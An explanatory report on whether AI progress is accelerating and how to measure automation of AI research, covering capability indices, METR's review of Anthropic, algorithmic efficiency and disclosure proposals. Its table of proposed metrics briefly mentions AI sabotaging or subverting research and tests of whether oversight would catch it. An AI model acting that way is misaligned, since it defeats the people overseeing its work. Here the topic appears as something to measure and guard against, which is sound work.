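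The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, joins many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a method for comparing people who sat different exams. The method looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the scores. In the version Epoch uses for individual mathematics questions, a model's chance of a correct answer is:

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. A model three units better has a 95 percent chance, and another unit of ability adds only 3 points, so harder questions are needed to tell the best models apart.

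Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same test. If one took only an easy test and the other only a hard one, the scores of a third model that took both show how much harder the second test is. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

### The acceleration of 2024

In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by 15 a year afterwards. That is 1.85 times as fast, with a 90 percent interval from 1.3 to 3.1.

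Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (here, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and a coding test called WeirdML V2. Epoch fitted eight curves to the early data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted later scores, because a flexible curve can fit past data very well and still predict badly.

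Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so Epoch attributes the acceleration to them. These models arrived at the same time as heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computing power per answer, so the data can't separate the effects of these changes.

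WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models to compare against. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically, so progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

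Epoch AI's first analysis put the break five months before the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, but it required the lines before and after the break to meet. In an update using data from September 2026, Epoch AI puts the pace at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others, and the reasoning line starts 4.7 points higher. Extended backwards, these two lines meet about seven months before the first reasoning model (4.7 / (14 − 6) years), so a fit that doesn't allow a jump would put the break too early.

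AI-assisted research probably did not cause this acceleration. The coding agents of 2024 were weak, and even the tools of early 2025 slowed down the experienced developers in METR's trial. The pace of AI progress can therefore nearly double without much help from AI.

The best public scores also show no sign of a second acceleration. They followed a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026. Extending that line to late August gives a score of almost 165, but the best model in Epoch's data was still at 162.5.

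### The choice of unit

A more basic objection is that capability has no natural unit. To say that progress is twice as fast, we have to assume that going from 130 to 140 points is as much progress as going from 150 to 160. Suppose the time horizon of models rises from one hour to two in the first year, and from two hours to four in the second. Progress was twice as fast in the second year if we measure it in hours, but constant if we count doublings.

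A gradual acceleration can disappear if we choose a different scale. A sudden break is harder to remove, because a smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor. But Epoch's estimates use years of data on each side of the break, so they still depend partly on the scale.

One measure can also show progress when another shows almost none. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

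Revenue has a natural unit, but it can mislead in another way, because the combined revenue of several companies can accelerate even if none of them is growing faster than before. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total's growth rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it.

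### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the earlier trend on Anthropic's version of the index. In the two months since Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had made progress that would have taken roughly eight months at the old pace.

This could have been chance. If each release has a 5 percent chance of landing above the expected range, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of 20 will (1 − 0.95²⁰), and people will write about that one.

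A larger training run could also explain the faster progress, since Mythos Preview was the first of a class of models larger than Opus. If so, progress should have returned to its old pace afterwards, from a higher level, whereas the faster pace should have continued if AI-assisted research was responsible.

Data from later models suggest both a one-time jump and a lasting increase in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show just a single jump at Mythos, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the data and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if the pace afterwards is also 1.63 times the earlier pace. A lasting increase could still come from better ideas or more experiments, not only from AI's help.

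### Anthropic's pace since October 2025

In an assessment published in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in the previous 19 months. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this estimate, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

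METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. Outsiders can't check the 80 percent estimate because of Anthropic's redactions.

The figure would also require a very large uplift in researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI would have to make researchers about ten times as fast to double Anthropic's pace. Cotra also thinks the company has already crossed its own threshold for such a doubling. In March, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift by a factor of only 4. In October, some put it as high as 12 in informal polls, but METR gave those polls little weight.

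The blogger nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed no such break until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later, which would explain why growth in the industry's best score hasn't sped up twice.

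Epoch's public scores give this some support. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by 22 a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But Fable 5 belongs to the larger class of models. Ending with Claude Opus 5 in July instead gives a later pace of only 18 points a year. These figures are rough because each depends on just two models.

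If late adoption of reinforcement learning fully explains Anthropic's acceleration, its pace should now stay constant or slow down. If AI-assisted research is producing models that speed up research further, the pace should keep rising, and other companies with similar models should speed up too. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November scored well above Fable 5.2, but one more high score isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

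### Algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and algorithmic efficiency measures this reduction. If the compute needed falls from 12 units to 4 in a year, efficiency has tripled. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3-fold to 60-fold.

Two pairs of models from Epoch AI's data produce almost as wide a range. The models in each pair have nearly the same time horizon. Training compute is in units of 10²⁴ operations.

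| Earlier model | Later model | Time horizon | Training compute | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 5 minutes | 21 → 7.8 | 1.9 times |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 18 to 19 minutes | 27 → 3.4 | 55 times |

The second calculation extrapolates an eightfold saving over six months to a 55-fold gain over a year. It also treats any difference between Anthropic and DeepSeek as progress by the whole field, though DeepSeek may already have been more efficient in June. The compute figures are uncertain too, and GPT-4's could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 44.

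Estimates also differ because a model that learns from a stronger model's output needs less training of its own, and the calculation leaves out the compute used for the stronger model. The saving from a method can also depend on the size of the training run. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one method raises efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and 4-fold in a run 100,000 times larger, so a researcher who tests the method on small models would find almost no progress.

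AI companies know both their training compute and their models' scores. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, less than outsiders had usually assumed. Epoch had estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 and scored lower than any of the main Claude models of 2026.

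This makes larger training runs a poor explanation for most of Anthropic's recent progress. They could still explain the Mythos jump, because "most" allows exceptions, as a commenter points out in reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The evidence also doesn't show whether people or AI found the better algorithms. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish expects that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even without much larger training runs.

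### Different causes of the same acceleration

A model's capability depends on its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. It would also grow twelvefold if training compute grew threefold and efficiency fourfold, and the model's capability scores would look the same.

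Even if we know that efficiency is responsible, its growth can have several causes. Suppose research on algorithms has become twice as fast. With Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experimental compute, any of these changes could explain it:

| Explanation | Staff | Experimental compute | Researcher uplift from AI | Progress per unit of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | 1× | 1× | 3.5× | 1× |
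| Hiring and more chips | 1.5× | 2.8× | 1× | 1× |
| A mixture | 1.5× | 2× | 1.3× | 1× |
| A breakthrough | 1× | 1× | 1× | 2× |

The last row resembles the arrival of reasoning models. No series of benchmark scores, however long or precise, can tell these cases apart.

Data on staff numbers and experimental compute would narrow down the possible explanations. If a company had 1.5 times the staff and twice the experimental compute, these would account for a 1.7-fold speed-up, leaving a factor of about 1.2 for AI and breakthroughs together. To separate those two, we would need other evidence, such as experiments on uplift or records of where the important ideas came from.

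Experimental compute also complicates the measurement, because AI may be the reason a company buys more of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that faster researchers give Anthropic a strong incentive to expand its experimental compute, and that accounting for this expansion lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80 percent to less than half. Suppose uplift and experimental compute both double, so that research goes twice as fast. AI alone would have made research 1.46 times as fast, which is 46 percent of the gain. But if Anthropic bought the extra chips only because of AI, none of the gain would have happened without AI.

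A constant pace would be just as hard to interpret, because improvements get harder to find. Suppose a company needs 50 percent more research effort each year to keep the same pace, while its staff and chips provide only 20 percent more. AI would have to raise effort by another 25 percent (1.5 / 1.2) each year to keep progress from slowing, and the scores would show no acceleration.

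## Proposed measures of research automation

To explain why a company's models are improving faster, we need to know how its staff, its chips and its use of AI have changed, and companies publish little of this. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics that would help, in four groups:

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experimental | AI's scores on research tasks; trials comparing people, AI and teams of both; tests of whether oversight would catch sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; gains in compute efficiency |
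| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work, by how closely people reviewed it; incidents in which AI subverted research |
| Organizational | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; distribution of compute; capital share of research spending; lists of what AI may do without approval |

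Six of these measures mainly concern oversight, meaning whether people still understand AI's research work and can catch its errors or sabotage. The other eight track how far automation has gone or how fast AI is improving. Of those eight, benchmark scores, estimates of compute efficiency and some staff surveys are already public. Publishing the other five would add a lot to public knowledge.

### Trials with people, AI and teams

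METR's trials compared people working with and without AI. Chan and colleagues would add a group in which AI works alone, to show how much people still contribute. Suppose the three groups get these average scores on the same research tasks:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together | AI adds | People add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Year 2 | 50 | 65 | 75 | 25 | 10 |
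| Year 3 | 50 | 90 | 90 | 40 | 0 |

AI's counterfactual contribution on these tasks is the joint score minus the score of people alone, and people's contribution is the joint score minus the score of AI alone. By the third year people add nothing, so a company could automate these tasks completely.

The scores also depend on how skilled the participants are, so a trial with different people a year later may not be comparable. They depend on the tasks too, since long, vague projects favour teams, while AI alone does better on well-defined work that it can split into parallel pieces. A better joint score shows that human review is still useful if the person's job is to review AI's work, but not if the two work side by side without interacting.

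### Researchers' time

Chan and colleagues suggest software that records researchers' computer activity and uses AI to sort it into categories, such as writing code, designing experiments, instructing AI agents and reviewing the agents' output. As automation rises, researchers will probably spend less time doing research tasks themselves and more time directing and checking AI.

The mix can also change when a company's priorities change. For example, researchers may spend a month debugging after a large training run fails. The software would miss any thinking people do away from the computer, and employees may not want it to monitor them.

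These records would show how many hours researchers now spend coding, which Kwa's estimate of uplift lacked. Those hours would indicate how easily code can replace researchers' other work, which will matter more for the estimate if code output keeps growing. Because the records would start now, they couldn't show how much time researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa had to assume.

### Staff, chips and spending

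A company that automates research might need fewer researchers, so falling headcount could be a sign of automation. But AI can make researchers more valuable as long as some essential tasks still need a person, so a company might keep hiring until it has automated almost everything. Headcount also depends on funding, the labour market and changes in strategy. Chan and colleagues would also track how much performance varies among researchers, which may increase if some people get much more out of AI than others.

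The distribution of compute is how a company divides its computing power among training, experiments, serving customers and running models for its own use. The share for internal use should rise as agents do more research. The ratio of internal use to customer use helps to separate automation from growth, because it stays the same if a company simply doubles in size. But the ratio also rises if customers leave, and it falls if the company finds a way to run its agents with less compute.

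The capital share is spending on compute for research divided by all research spending, including salaries. It should rise as AI takes over work that people used to do, but other changes can have the same effect. Suppose a company spends $60 million on compute and $40 million on staff:

| Change | Compute ($ million) | Staff ($ million) | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 60% |
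| Chips cost 50 percent more | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Training runs grow | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Agents replace a quarter of the staff | 67.5 | 30 | 69% |

Only the last row describes automation. The distribution of compute, measured in operations rather than dollars, can distinguish the three cases. If chips get more expensive, the company spends more without running more operations. Larger training runs add operations for training, and agents add operations for internal use. Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics because each has weaknesses that others can offset.

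### A list of research tasks

Another approach is to list everything AI researchers do and track how much of it AI can take over. Economists usually do this with O\*NET, a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations and their tasks. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 major studies of AI's effect on work and found that most relied heavily on the database.

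O\*NET's task descriptions are too broad for measuring the automation of AI research. The closest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first of its 15 tasks is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Nearly everything an AI engineer does fits that description, so a rating of how far AI has automated it would mean very little.

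Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of over 60 tasks in six categories, which follow the research cycle. One category covers monitoring training runs and tests, keeping clusters of chips working, and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI split a task in two if AI might automate its parts at very different times. It also divided tasks that need research "taste" more finely, because people disagree about how well AI can do them. Researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas, so a list that combined the two would hide an important difference. OpenAI has already used Epoch AI's list to sort its agents' output.

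Epoch AI rated each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). At 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the result. The ratings are Epoch's own judgements, which it calls quite subjective.

We compute the share of tasks automated by choosing a cut-off rating and finding the fraction of tasks rated at or above it. If 12 of 60 tasks are rated 4 or 5, a cut-off of 4 gives a share of 20 percent. If another 18 are rated 3, a cut-off of 3 gives 50 percent. A trend in this share is therefore meaningful only if the cut-off and the raters' standards stay the same.

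A simple count also gives a minor task as much weight as a major one. We could instead weight each task by the hours it used to take people, but this can be even more misleading. Suppose a researcher spends 4 hours a week making 20 charts, at 12 minutes each, and the other 36 hours on work that AI can't do. Then AI takes over the charts, and because they now take the researcher almost no time, the researcher asks for 1,000 a week. These would take 200 hours by hand. The researcher now spends all 40 hours on the other work, so AI does 83 percent of the work when weighted by the hours it would have taken people (200 / 240). But the researcher gets only 11 percent more of the other work done (40 / 36), and most of the extra charts may be useless.

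We could avoid this by keeping the weights from the old working week, in which charts took 10 percent of the time. But those weights go out of date, because a new task such as checking agents' work would have zero weight. Some old tasks may also disappear, such as Epoch AI's example of writing a memo to summarize results, which AI systems may not need if they can share information in other ways. Future AI systems might even make progress in ways unlike human research, which a list of human tasks would not include.

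The share of tasks automated may barely change when automation has the largest effect. Suppose research needs 60 tasks in fixed proportions, each takes people the same time, and AI does automated tasks instantly. Automating 30 tasks doubles the speed of research, and automating 59 makes it 60 times as fast. Once the last task is automated, human time no longer limits the speed of research, but the share rises only from 98 to 100 percent. Chan and colleagues warn that their metrics have the same problem if a single activity, such as setting the direction of research, holds everything else back.

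### Early and late indicators

In January 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published indicators from an expert workshop it had held the previous July. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, sort them into three classes:

- **Broad abilities:** completing tasks that take people a long time, handling messy tasks with unclear goals, and learning new facts and skills on the fly.
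- **Benchmarks for AI research:** a ladder that runs from engineering to conducting experiments, having ideas, and finally strategy and leadership.
- **Signs inside companies:** research spending, hiring, the size of the tasks people delegate to AI, changes in what the work involves, the gap between internal and public models, the measured pace of AI research, and researchers' impressions.

Toner and colleagues identify three indicators as both especially valuable and feasible to collect now: the length of tasks AI can complete, the measured pace of AI research, and researchers' impressions. Measures of AI's abilities, including benchmarks, can give early warning because AI has to be able to do a task before companies can rely on it. Indicators from inside companies reflect real use but tend to change later. Hiring may change later still, since a company can stop relying on its researchers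 before it lets any of them go.

The benchmark ladder may give little warning, because AI might reach the top rung only shortly before research is fully automated. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how long AI takes to reach each lower rung. They knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy, though METR has recently tested how well AI designs evaluations, which is a step toward such benchmarks.

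A growing gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one may mean that the company values the model more for research than for sale. But *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a policy blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models. Blocked releases would widen the gap even if AI did no research.

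Participants in the workshop also doubted that better data would settle how far automation will go. People who expect slow progress can say that the tasks AI has automated were the easy ones, while people who expect fast progress can say that better tools will soon handle the tasks where AI gets stuck. One useful test is whether researchers keep finding new tasks that only people can do. If they do, people may remain central to research even as AI automates everything on today's list. To run this test, Epoch AI would have to keep adding tasks to its list as the work changes.

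### Who collects the data

AI companies already collect some of these measures. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

Companies also have voluntary safety frameworks with thresholds for automated research. According to Chan and colleagues, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's framework recommends strong security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. A company has to judge its own progress to apply such thresholds, and outsiders may see only its conclusion.

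Outside evaluators can learn more if a company gives them access. METR's assessment of Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. The evaluators interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Several of these match Chan and colleagues' metrics. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

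Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but can't check the conclusions drawn from it.

Access to the private version of Anthropic's August report still made a difference, because it expressed less certainty than the public version that AI had not yet doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator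 implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The law requires much less than these proposals. California makes large developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and the European Union requires some disclosure of training compute. Toner and colleagues say that these rules reveal little about how far research automation has gone. By August 2026, three American states had laws on safety frameworks, according to ARI.

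ARI proposes reports modelled on those that public companies file with the US financial regulator. Developers would report on research automation every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a major change. The reports would have to include measures that an examiner can check, such as the share of compute that goes to autonomous work and the share of AI's output that a person examined. Developers' own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work AI had done, would only supplement these measures.

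The proposal covers developers that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. Most Claude models of 2026 used less compute than that, so the proposal could miss important companies that reach the frontier efficiently. ARI expects compute to become a worse guide over time and would have the regulator adjust the threshold.

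Congress is considering broader measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. It also reports that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Evaluating a finished model shows what it can do, but not how much AI helped to build it. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), Representative Ro Khanna was planning a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Such a ban would need a definition and a measure of self-improvement, because leading companies already use AI to build AI.

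Official statistics cannot replace these measures, because government surveys of business research publish spending and staff totals for whole industries, which combine a few frontier AI companies with many others. The surveys could still help with definitions. Chan and colleagues note that standard tax definitions of research would make it easier to compare capital shares between companies.

### The case against disclosure

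Companies have good commercial reasons for secrecy. Rivals can learn from compute figures how many chips a company has and how productively it uses them, and many companies stopped publishing their training compute in 2024. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If such information does help other developers, publishing evidence that AI research is accelerating could accelerate it further.

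ARI proposes keeping the filings confidential. The government would publish combined figures, and companies would publish summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight. This deals with most of the commercial objection, but forecasters outside government would learn much less. Combined figures may also reveal more than intended when few companies report. If only two reported, each could work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total.

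Mandatory reporting could also make companies less open. Some workshop participants with government experience told CSET that companies were willing to share information informally. Legal requirements might give company lawyers more say over what to share, and the required measures could become outdated. ARI would put only broad categories into law and leave the details to the regulator, which should keep the measures current. It would also never penalize a company for a truthful disclosure alone, but lawyers would still check every filing because knowingly false statements would carry penalties.

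Companies could also game the measures to make their research look more or less automated. For example, a company could make its agents' work look less autonomous by having an employee approve every result, but an employee who approves 500 results in an eight-hour day spends less than a minute on each. ARI would therefore check whether reviewers have enough time and information to judge the work. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organizations collect some of the data. Toner and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers, because most existing protections cover only illegal conduct.

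The table gives rough ratings for the measures of automation and progress. Only trials and surveys directly compare work done with and without AI, though survey answers are guesses.

| Measure | Timeliness | Resistance to gaming | Closeness to counterfactual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | High: ability comes before use | Medium: companies can train for the tests | Low: a score doesn't show what people would have done |
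| Trials comparing people, AI and teams | Medium: trials take time to run | High if outsiders choose the tasks | High, but only for the tasks tested |
| Compute efficiency | Medium: requires new models | Medium: depends on the choice of benchmarks | Low: people can also cause the gains |
| Staff surveys | High: quick to repeat | Low: wording and self-interest affect answers | Medium: the right question, but uncertain answers |
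| Researchers' time | Medium: changes as people adopt AI | Medium: depends on the categories | Medium: helps to estimate uplift |
| Headcount | Low: may fall only near full automation | Medium: companies can relabel staff | Low: many other causes |
| Distribution of compute | Medium: changes as agents do more | Medium: depends on the categories | Low: measures use, not results |
| Capital share | Low: follows spending decisions | High if auditors check the accounts | Low: many other causes |
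| Share of tasks automated | Medium: needs regular new ratings | Low while ratings are subjective | Low: ignores bottlenecks and value |
| Size of tasks delegated to AI | Medium: changes as people trust AI more | Medium: outsiders can check samples | Low: people might have done the tasks as fast |
| Gap between internal and public models | Medium: visible only if companies disclose it | Low: companies choose when to release | Low: safety or regulation can delay a release |
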